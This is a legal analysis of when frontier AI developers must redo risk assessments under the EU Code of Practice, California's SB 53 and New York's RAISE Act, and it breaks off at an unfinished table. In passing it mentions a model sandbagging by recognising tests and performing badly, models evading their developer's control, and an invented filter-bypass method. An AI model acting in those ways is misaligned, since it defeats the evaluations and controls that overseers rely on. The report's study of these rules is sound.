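# When frontier AI developers must redo their risk assessments: the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

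## What are the three regimes, and what does each call a risk assessment?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out cyberattacks without supervision. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. This work is a risk assessment. It can be sound at release and wrong a year later, because by then the developer may have trained the model further or connected it to new tools, users may have found ways around the safeguards, and outside researchers may have discovered abilities that the first tests missed.

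Three legal instruments affect whether the developer must then redo its risk assessment. One is the Safety and Security Chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text based on a binding regulation. The other two are state laws in the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fall under all three. The Code specifies the steps of a risk assessment, while the state laws largely leave them to each developer. This difference explains much of how the three regimes differ on reassessment.

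### The Code and the regulation behind it

The binding law in Europe is the AI Act. Its Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The Code is meant to supply the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers of general-purpose models and do not affect reassessment.

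CSET describes the benefit of signing the Code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that whoever follows the Code complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says, slightly more cautiously, that signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance and that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, will review the Code at least every two years, and each signatory then decides whether to sign the new version.

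The Commission's list of signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, the part relevant to this report. Meta is not on the list. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

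A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The company can also expect more requests for information and model access throughout its models' life, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. Meta, which did not sign, has therefore not committed to the Code's rules on redoing an assessment, but the Commission still suggests that it compare its own measures with them.

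The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists among their subjects the outside evaluation of models and the monitoring of models already on the market. In late October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of one of the Code's ten commitments, with a checklist for assigning responsibility for risk inside a company.

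Whether a model counts depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the Code's drafters warned that this threshold might soon no longer suit its purpose. They also wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, so most of the 21 signatories are probably outside the Safety and Security Chapter in practice.

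### The two state statutes

SB 53 is a statute, so it binds every company within its scope. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report certain incidents, but almost all the risk assessment duties fall on large ones. The AI Act's presumption has no revenue test, so a small company with a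 model trained using, say, 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under Article 55 but under neither state law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with a memorandum objecting that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The December text covered developers based on how much they spent on computing, and the amendment replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 nearly word for word. Hochul signed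 the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Commentary written before the December 2025 agreement often describes duties that no longer exist.

The RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. It covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DIGIT, here called the DFS office), which may write further rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide reports that New York's registration portal is open and that the Attorney General announced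 an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

### Could federal law displace the state statutes?

Under the doctrine of preemption, a federal law can override state law on the same subject. SB 53 has a clause under which it would give way to any such law. The RAISE Act has no such clause, but a valid federal statute would still override it. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed one.

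Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have taken several forms. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order directing the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge them. It followed with a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of the administration's three measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted at the end of November.

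The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Its House sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July. It covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California and New York use. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are nearly the same subjects that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

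On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the bill's clause into a floor, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive; the full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats had by then won majorities in both houses, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. If the floor becomes law, someone would have to decide which state duties are stricter than the federal ones and therefore survive. The White House also has a voluntary accord with six companies, which leaves the state statutes unchanged. On 3 December it announced that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials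 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The definition of a risk limits what can make an assessment of it out of date. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage. An appendix to the Code adds four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people.

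California and New York use the term "catastrophic risk" and define it identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
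- it acts, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Even then, the statutes exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. An earlier version of the New York bill was narrower in one respect, because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that this wording has been removed.

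These definitions give different results in realistic cases. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to break into payment networks, with a person choosing each target and approving each step, and the attack destroys property worth $2 billion. The loss is large enough for the US definition of catastrophic risk. But the clause on cyberattacks does not apply because the model acted under meaningful human supervision, so the event falls outside the definition unless the model also escaped someone's control. Under the Code, it is plainly a case of cyber offence. The US definition also requires a "single incident", which can exclude harm that builds up slowly. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would total $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold.

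### What each regime means by an assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls a risk assessment "a multi-step process", prescribes its stages and makes tests of the model integral to it. The signatory first identifies and lists the risks and writes scenarios of how each could come about. It then analyses each risk by gathering evidence from outside the model, such as research literature and records of past incidents, evaluating what the model can do and tends to do, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with acceptance criteria it set beforehand, leaving a safety margin because tests may have missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards or restricts the model and repeats the stages.

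The signatory must finish this full process before it places the model on the EU market, and must repeat it when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. In between, it runs lighter evaluations, often automated, at points it has set in advance by time elapsed, computing power used, stage of development or breadth of access. A signatory can therefore test a model continually without redoing the full assessment.

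SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such procedure, and neither defines "assessment". Both require a large developer to write a document explaining how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews its assessments when deciding to deploy a model, and how it deals with risks from using its models internally. Gluck observes that neither law mandates any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. One company could satisfy either law with a month of expert trials and another with a set of automated questions. A large developer must also comply with the document it has written, so a promise to retest a model can become a legal duty.

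### The documents

That document is the framework, which all three regimes require. It is company-wide. According to the law firm Kennedys, the European version should cover every model the company is developing, selling or using. Other documents deal with particular models or with the company's own use of them.

| Document | Regime | Who writes it | Who reads it | Company or model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
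| Framework | Code | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | The AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary only where this helps to reduce risk | Company |
| Framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public, on the developer's website | Company |
| Model Report | Code | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | The AI Office, before release; public summary on the same condition | One model |
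| Transparency report | SB 53, RAISE Act | All frontier developers; only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public, no later than deployment | One model |
| Internal-use summary | SB 53, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state, in confidence | The company's own use of its models, possibly several |

The Model Report and the transparency report look alike but have different purposes. In a Model Report, the signatory must justify to a regulator its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. A transparency report must summarise what the developer assessed and found. Developers may include the transparency report in the system card, the technical document they commonly publish with a new model, and may redact the report to protect trade secrets or public safety.

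Internal-use summaries go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and, from 2027, to the DFS office in New York. Both statutes provide for confidential submission and exempt the summaries from public-records law, although Gluck's comparison treats them as part of the public transparency report. The separate statement that large developers file when they register in New York lists owners, addresses and contacts, and contains nothing about risk.

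### Four duties that are easy to confuse

These laws involve four separate duties that are often confused. Reporting means telling an authority that an incident has happened. Reviewing means checking whether the general procedures in the company's framework are still adequate. Reassessing means redoing all or part of the risk assessment of a particular model. Publishing means making all or part of the result public. A single event may set off several of these duties, one or none. Some duties have a trigger, which is an event or finding that makes them due, and others have a cadence, which is a fixed interval at which they fall due even if nothing has happened.

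The annual review shows why the distinction matters. Both state statutes require a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework at least once per year". Suppose that a company tests a model for biological-weapons risk, releases it in February 2027, and reviews its framework that November. Staff find that a national standard cited in the framework has a newer edition, and they rewrite the passage on outside testers. The company judges the change material, so it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days, as the law requires. This completes the annual review, although nobody has retested the model and the February assessment is unchanged, even if users have since found ways around the safeguards. The result would be different only if the company had promised in its framework to retest the model at each review.

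The Code's yearly check is also a review of the framework, but a somewhat more thorough one. The signatory must examine whether its procedures are adequate and whether it has followed them, and explain any failure to follow them. The check should therefore reveal a reassessment that was due but never happened, though the signatory would still have to redo the risk assessment itself.

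## What makes a signatory of the EU Code redo an assessment?

A signatory must redo a model's risk assessment when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". This test is in Measure 7.6, one of the numbered measures that make up the chapter's ten commitments. For its most capable models, a signatory must also repeat the process at least every six months, with some exceptions. Other measures determine what information the signatory must collect, how much of the assessment it must redo and how quickly.

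### Continuous checks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists three continuous checks in Measure 1.2. The signatory runs light evaluations of the model, monitors it after release, and takes account of what it learns about serious incidents, meaning events where a model led to certain listed harms.

The Code calls the preset points for light evaluations "trigger points". At a trigger point, the signatory must only run the light evaluation, and if the result is reassuring, it need do nothing more. The signatory chooses its own trigger points but must describe and justify them in its framework.

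If a result is worrying, the signatory can broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one. Suppose a scheduled test shows a model answering chemistry questions better than it did at release, because the company's testers have learned to prompt it more skilfully. The company could ask chemists to test the model on that subject alone, which would be a partial reassessment. If the chemists' findings gave the company reasonable grounds to doubt its justification for accepting the risk, it would have to carry out a full assessment.

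### The full assessment

In the full four-step process, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. When identifying the risks, it must consider information from its monitoring and from past incidents and near misses (situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not).

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that reaches the fourth step with a model already on sale must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary while the work continues. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable.

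The tests in a full assessment are far more demanding than the light evaluations. Under Appendix 3 (Samwald et al.), testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must check how well the safeguards withstand attack. The suitable period given for designing, running and analysing most tests is at least 20 business days. Qualified outside evaluators must usually test the model too. A company therefore has a commercial reason to argue that a light check was enough.

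However, a "full" reassessment may involve redoing only a small part of the original work. The signatory need not duplicate parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". For example, if a company gives its model the ability to run code on other computers, its old tests of cyberattack skills are probably obsolete, but its tests of whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent may still be sound. The company decides which parts to keep, and no measure expressly requires it to justify keeping each one. But it must explain in a changelog how and why it has updated the Model Report, and keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office requests them.

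### What does "materially undermined" mean?

The test in Measure 7.6 applies to the justification in the signatory's Model Report, rather than to the risk itself. The justification can fail even though the model is no more dangerous than before, for example if the company learns that the model recognised the tests and deliberately performed badly on them. The risk can also increase without undermining the justification. Suppose a company considers a model acceptable as long as it completes fewer than 10 of 20 simulated attacks, and the model completes 3. If better prompting raises that to 4, the safety margin probably covers the difference.

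"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof. The signatory cannot wait until it knows that the risk is unacceptable, because the reassessment is meant to determine whether it is. The word "reasonable" also suggests an objective standard, under which a sincere but careless belief that all was well would not excuse a company from reassessing.

Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

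- a condition under which the signatory expected its justification to fail has come about;
- the model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools and resources available to it have changed materially, or will do so;
- people's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will do so;
- serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one;
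- new developments cast doubt on whether the earlier tests reflect real-world behaviour, materially improve the available testing methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The Code's glossary does not define "materially". On a narrow reading, a development is material only if it would probably reverse the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. On a broader reading, a development is also material if it makes an important part of the argument fail, even if the conclusion might survive. The difference matters when a company relies on two safeguards, each of which it considers sufficient alone, and one stops working. Under the narrow reading, the company could leave its assessment as it is, but under the broader one it would have to check whether the remaining safeguard really is sufficient.

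The text gives some support to both readings. One of the Code's recitals (its introductory principles) calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, which supports the narrow reading. Another recital supports the broader reading, because it directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The last of the five examples also supports the broader reading, since an assessment can be materially inaccurate even if its conclusion happens to be right. The narrow reading also has a practical flaw, because a company would have to predict the outcome of a reassessment before deciding whether to do one, and it would base that prediction on the very assessment in doubt.

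The AI Office could settle the question. It may issue guidance on the Code's concepts, according to the European Commission's FAQ, but it does not appear to have done so for this test. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Its third meeting covered forecasting future risks and identifying harmful manipulation, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

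Scholars have written little about the phrase either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to update its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been materially undermined". This matches the Code's wording on when to review a framework but doesn't define it. The developer also wrote that, if monitoring shows a need, it may update its safety measures and its arguments that a model is safe. The paper comments that the developer could explain in more detail what would make an update necessary. The same criticism applies to Measure 7.6.

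### Conditions written in advance

The first of the five grounds leaves the least room for argument. Under Measure 7.2(2), the signatory must state in the Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and it must do so before release, when it doesn't yet know whether they will occur.

Suppose a company called Alder releases a model on 1 March 2027. Without safeguards the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, so Alder's justification depends on a filter that blocks requests for help with them. Testers who tried to get past the filter succeeded in 2% of attempts. Alder writes in its Model Report that the justification would fail if anyone found a repeatable method that succeeded in more than 10% of attempts.

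On 7 June an outsider submits such a method to Alder's bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. Alder's staff try it and get past the filter in 30% of attempts. This meets the written condition, so Alder must reassess the model. Staff don't need to debate whether 30% is "material", because Alder chose the threshold before release.

Alder goes through the four steps. It adds a scenario in which unskilled criminals buy the method online. It keeps its old results on what the model can do without safeguards, since nothing has cast doubt on them. It then tests the filter again and raises its estimate of the probability of harm. The risk is no longer acceptable, so Alder limits the model's cybersecurity functions to vetted customers, retrains the filter and starts again from the first step. This time testers succeed in only 1% of attempts, and Alder concludes that the risk is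 acceptable. Its staff write a new version of the Model Report with a changelog, and management approves it on Friday 6 August. Alder must give the AI Office access to the report by 13 August.

As for the other three duties, Alder has no serious incident to report, assuming that nobody used the method to cause harm. It probably has to review its framework early, because the Code's examples of grounds for an early review include a safeguard that has become materially less effective. It must publish a summary of the updated Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

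Alder made its task easier by putting a number in its condition. The Code requires a framework's risk tiers, which are the capability levels a company uses to judge acceptability, to be measurable, but it doesn't require this of the conditions in a Model Report. Another company could write that its justification would fail "if safeguards become significantly less effective", and would then face the same argument about wording as under the general test. A company could also choose a condition so extreme that it will almost certainly never be met.

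Such drafting has limited benefits for the company. The AI Office normally receives the conditions by the time of release and can question them, and the other four grounds apply whatever the company has written. The public has less opportunity to object, because a published summary must describe the assessment's results and the safeguards in general terms but need not include the conditions.

### How quickly must the signatory act?

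The Code sets precise limits for sending documents to the AI Office and a vague one for the reassessment itself.

| Situation | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The signatory becomes aware of grounds for an update | "A reasonable amount of time" to complete it |
| The signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Full assessment and updated Model Report before the change reaches the market |
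| The signatory confirms an updated Model Report | Five business days to give the AI Office access |
| The signatory needs longer to deliver the report | Up to 15 business days' delay, on conditions |

The Code sets no maximum for a "reasonable amount of time". It says signatories "should" complete an update within that time, whereas most of its commitments use "will". The best indication of what is reasonable is the 20 business days that Appendix 3 gives as suitable for most tests. A company that needs new tests can hardly finish in a week, but one that only has to revise an estimate would struggle to justify taking three months.

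The five-day period under Measure 7.7 gives little protection against delay, because it begins only when the update is "confirmed". The glossary defines "confirmed" as having received the approvals required under the company's own governance procedures. If Alder's management had left the finished document unsigned until October, the five days would not have begun until then, and the AI Office could have objected only that the whole process had taken unreasonably long. The six-monthly update might not have helped either. A signatory can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools and resources have not changed, and Alder's problem was a weakness in its filter.

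A signatory may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the signatory's reasons for accepting the risk, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. If the delay counts from the normal deadline, which seems the natural reading, Alder could have delivered its full report as late as 3 September. But the stated purpose of the delay is to make it easier to place a model on the market, so it suits a company about to release an upgrade better than one that has found a fault in a model already on sale.

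### Models that depend on another model's assessment

Some models reach the market with a reduced assessment because they resemble a model that a developer has already examined. Appendix 2 calls the examined model a "safe reference model" and the later one a "similarly safe or safer model". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it does most of the assessment work on Opus.

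To qualify, the smaller model must raise no materially different risk scenario and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light tests, apart from negligible differences. The signatory must also be unaware of any difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. *Code of Practice*, Zacherl's (2025) unofficial web copy of the text, specifies that the tests should cover both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. The official PDF, which Zacherl warns takes precedence, omits this detail.

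The signatory need not publish a summary of its Model Report or have outside evaluators test the smaller model. It can also skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk that the signatory has identified. These exemptions require a valid reference model, which must normally have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result. A model released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can qualify without this. Either kind of model loses its status as a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable.

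The signatory then has six months to find another suitable reference model. Otherwise it must treat the smaller model as subject to the whole chapter and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. A discovery about one model can therefore require a company to reassess several others, even if nobody has found a fault in them.

It is less clear how this six-month period fits with Measure 7.6. Suppose researchers show that a large model can help a novice make a nerve agent, and its developer had cited that model's safety as the main reason for accepting a smaller model's risk. The discovery undermines the justification for the smaller model too, so the developer should update the smaller model's report within a reasonable time, which may be much less than six months. The developer could argue that the six-month rule was written for exactly this case and takes precedence. The better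 reading is probably that the developer has up to six months to complete tests it had legitimately skipped but cannot ignore direct evidence about the smaller model in the meantime, since otherwise the least-tested models would be reassessed most slowly.

### Can a developer avoid reassessment by not looking?

Measure 7.6 arguably rewards companies for not looking for problems. A company that never examines how people use its model will seldom have grounds to believe that anything is wrong, and the time allowed for completing an update starts only when the company "becomes aware" of such grounds.

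Measure 3.5 resolves much of this objection by making monitoring a separate duty. From a model's release until its retirement from the market, the signatory must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities and effects. This information must help the signatory judge whether the risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) interprets this as a duty both to monitor and to decide whether an update is necessary. A company that chooses not to monitor therefore fails to adhere to Measure 3.5, whether or not it also fails to adhere to Measure 7.6. The AI Office could establish this from the company's monitoring practices, without having to show that the model had become more dangerous.

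Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods for monitoring a model, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. The signatory must consider these methods but need not use them all. If it runs its own products on the model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, it must monitor the model there.

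The signatory must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any chains-of-thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer). It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, for example on user data and public safety. It also may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Once evaluators have told the signatory about a dangerous ability, the signatory can no longer claim to be unaware of it, although it can still dispute whether the finding is material.

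A signatory could also try to avoid reassessment by monitoring only where problems are unlikely to appear. For example, a company might collect customer complaints and software faults but never check its logs for people seeking help with biological weapons. It would have many monitoring records but few grounds for reassessment. This would be hard to defend under the Code, because Commitment 3 includes monitoring in the analysis of each systemic risk the signatory has identified, and biological weapons are on the list of risks every signatory must cover. The company would have to explain how customer complaints could reveal that risk.

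Gaps remain even when a company monitors in good faith. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the relevant information into data on how people integrate and use a model, data from the applications built on it, and data on its impacts and on incidents. A developer can collect much of the integration and usage data itself. Other companies often hold the application data, and Measure 3.5 expressly requires monitoring inside applications only where the signatory provides or deploys them. For impacts and incidents, *Open Problems* argues that more robust analysis will need sustained funding and cooperation between disciplines. Outside scrutiny is also weaker for similarly safe or safer models, because the signatory need not give independent evaluators free access to them.

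The AI Office has begun to indicate what it expects. At the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, it explained how analysing usage after release can support monitoring and contribute to risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The presentation does not bind signatories, but it would make it harder for a company to argue that it had never considered analysing usage. The AI Office's formal requests for information in August also covered monitoring.

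The AI Office can request a signatory's records of its risk assessment, but the public sees much less. An outside researcher usually cannot tell whether a company looked for risks and found none or did not look. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that disclosure after release was one of developers' weakest areas in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on what they disclose.

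## Do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require an assessment to be redone?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act directly requires a developer to redo a model's risk assessment after release, whatever it learns about the model. Neither has a counterpart to the Code's Measure 7.6. Both do require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so under either statute it must reassess a model after a certain event only if it has promised to in that framework.

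### What SB 53 leaves out

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, as enacted, requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. Several concern assessment, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities and reviewing the results before deployment. None covers what the developer does when its assessment of a deployed model goes out of date.

The closest provision is paragraph (a)(6), which covers how the company revisits and updates its framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". It also covers how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report. The criteria are for updating the framework, not for redoing an assessment. For example, a company could write that it will update its framework whenever a US standards body publishes a new standard for testing models. It would then have named a criterion,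 as (a)(6) requires, but a new standard would not oblige it to retest any models.

The word "any" weakens the paragraph further. It most naturally means "whatever criteria there are", so a company with no criteria beyond the annual review could presumably say so. One could argue that companies must have some criteria, because the legislature would hardly have mentioned them otherwise and because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. Even then, a company would need only one criterion, which it could choose itself.

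Other parts of SB 53 come close to requiring companies to reassess risk, but none does. A company must summarise its risk assessments in a transparency report, but only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The internal-use summary covers "any assessment" of the risk from a company's own use of its models, so a company that made no assessment in the period arguably has nothing to summarise. A company reporting a critical safety incident must describe it and explain why it qualifies as one, but need not say whether the model's risk assessment still holds.

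The statute refers to a single "release date" and a single "decision to deploy", which suggests that deployment happens once for each version of a model. A lawyer could argue, less convincingly, that because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, a company deploys its model again each time it signs up a customer, and so must keep reviewing its assessment.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models. Suppose a company states at release that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and its staff discover a year later that it can. If the company then repeats the claim to reporters, it probably breaks this rule. If it merely leaves the old report on its website, it less clearly breaks the rule, because SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.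 In either case, the company can protect itself by withdrawing the claim, without retesting the model.

The California legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings give the legislature's reasons for acting and do not themselves impose duties. However, SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so someone harmed by a model could still argue in a negligence suit that a careful developer would have reassessed it.

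### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A large developer that does not comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty. How much this achieves depends on the framework's wording, as two invented examples show.

A company called Birch writes: "We will repeat our cyberattack assessment of a released model within 60 days if its score on our monthly cyber test rises more than 10 percentage points above its score at release." Birch releases a model in February 2027 with a score of 22%. On 6 September the model scores 35%, because Birch has connected it to better software for carrying out long tasks. The increase is 13 points, so Birch must repeat the assessment by 5 November.

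If Birch misses that date, California's Attorney General need only prove what the framework said, what the model scored and that Birch did not repeat the assessment. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. Birch cannot argue that the increase was harmless, because its clause makes no such exception. It also cannot avoid the duty by skipping the monthly test, provided that its framework commits it to running one.

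The clause still has a weakness because SB 53 lets the company decide what an assessment involves. Birch might satisfy the clause with an afternoon of automated questions unless its framework requires more for the cyberattack assessment, such as six weeks of trials by outside specialists. An enforceable promise to reassess therefore has to specify the triggering event, the deadline and the work required.

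Another company, Cedar, writes, "We monitor our released models and may revisit our risk assessments where appropriate in light of significant new information." Its model improves by the same 13 points, and Cedar does nothing, which the word "may" allows. If Cedar had written "will", the Attorney General would have to prove that a reassessment was appropriate, and Cedar could respond with the minutes of a meeting at which its staff discussed the score and decided that no further work was necessary. The case would probably succeed only on extreme facts, for example if Cedar's own staff had written that the old assessment was worthless.

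Even Cedar's clause has some legal effect, because "we monitor our released models" is a statement of fact. If nobody at Cedar monitors them, the company is not following its framework and has probably also made a misleading statement about it.

Birch is more careful than Cedar but has taken on more legal risk. A lawyer advising a developer therefore has a reason to recommend Cedar's wording, or to leave the subject out. Developers also have reasons to choose Birch's wording, such as reassuring customers and the public.

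European rules may also lead companies to be more precise. The Code requires a signatory's framework to include trigger points for light evaluations. If the signatory publishes a single framework to satisfy both Europe and California, California's Attorney General could also enforce those trigger points. A company that wanted to avoid this could write two documents and give the more detailed one only to the AI Office.

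None of this applies to smaller frontier developers, even if they have trained an equally capable model, because SB 53 does not require them to have a framework.

### Changing the promise

A company can also rewrite its framework. Under section 22757.12(b)(2), a large developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The period starts with the change, so the public may learn of it a month after it took effect. No authority has to approve the change, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. A company could comply by truthfully writing that a trigger had proved too expensive.

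SB 53 does not define "material" here. Deleting Birch's clause would almost certainly be material, while correcting an address would not. Raising Birch's trigger from 10 points to 12 is less clear, but the company would be wise to publish that change because it affects when the company must act.

The statute does not settle whether Birch could escape its November deadline by deleting the clause on 4 November. Birch would then have until 4 December to publish the new framework, and it would argue that on 5 November its framework no longer contained a deadline. The better view is probably that the duty arose on 6 September, when the model reached the score, and that a later deletion does not cancel it. Unless Birch published the change at once, the public version would also still have contained the promise on the day it fell due. It is much clearer that Birch could have deleted the clause in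 August, before the model reached the score, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

A change to the framework can also require a developer to look again at older models. Suppose Birch lowers the score at which it considers a model dangerous from 50% to 30%. If its framework requires certain safeguards for every model above the threshold, the model released in February, now at 35%, needs them. If the framework instead requires Birch to compare each new model with the threshold before release, which SB 53 also permits, the change affects only future models.

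### The amended RAISE Act

The amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, has the same rules on nearly all of these points, in almost the same words.

| Point | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
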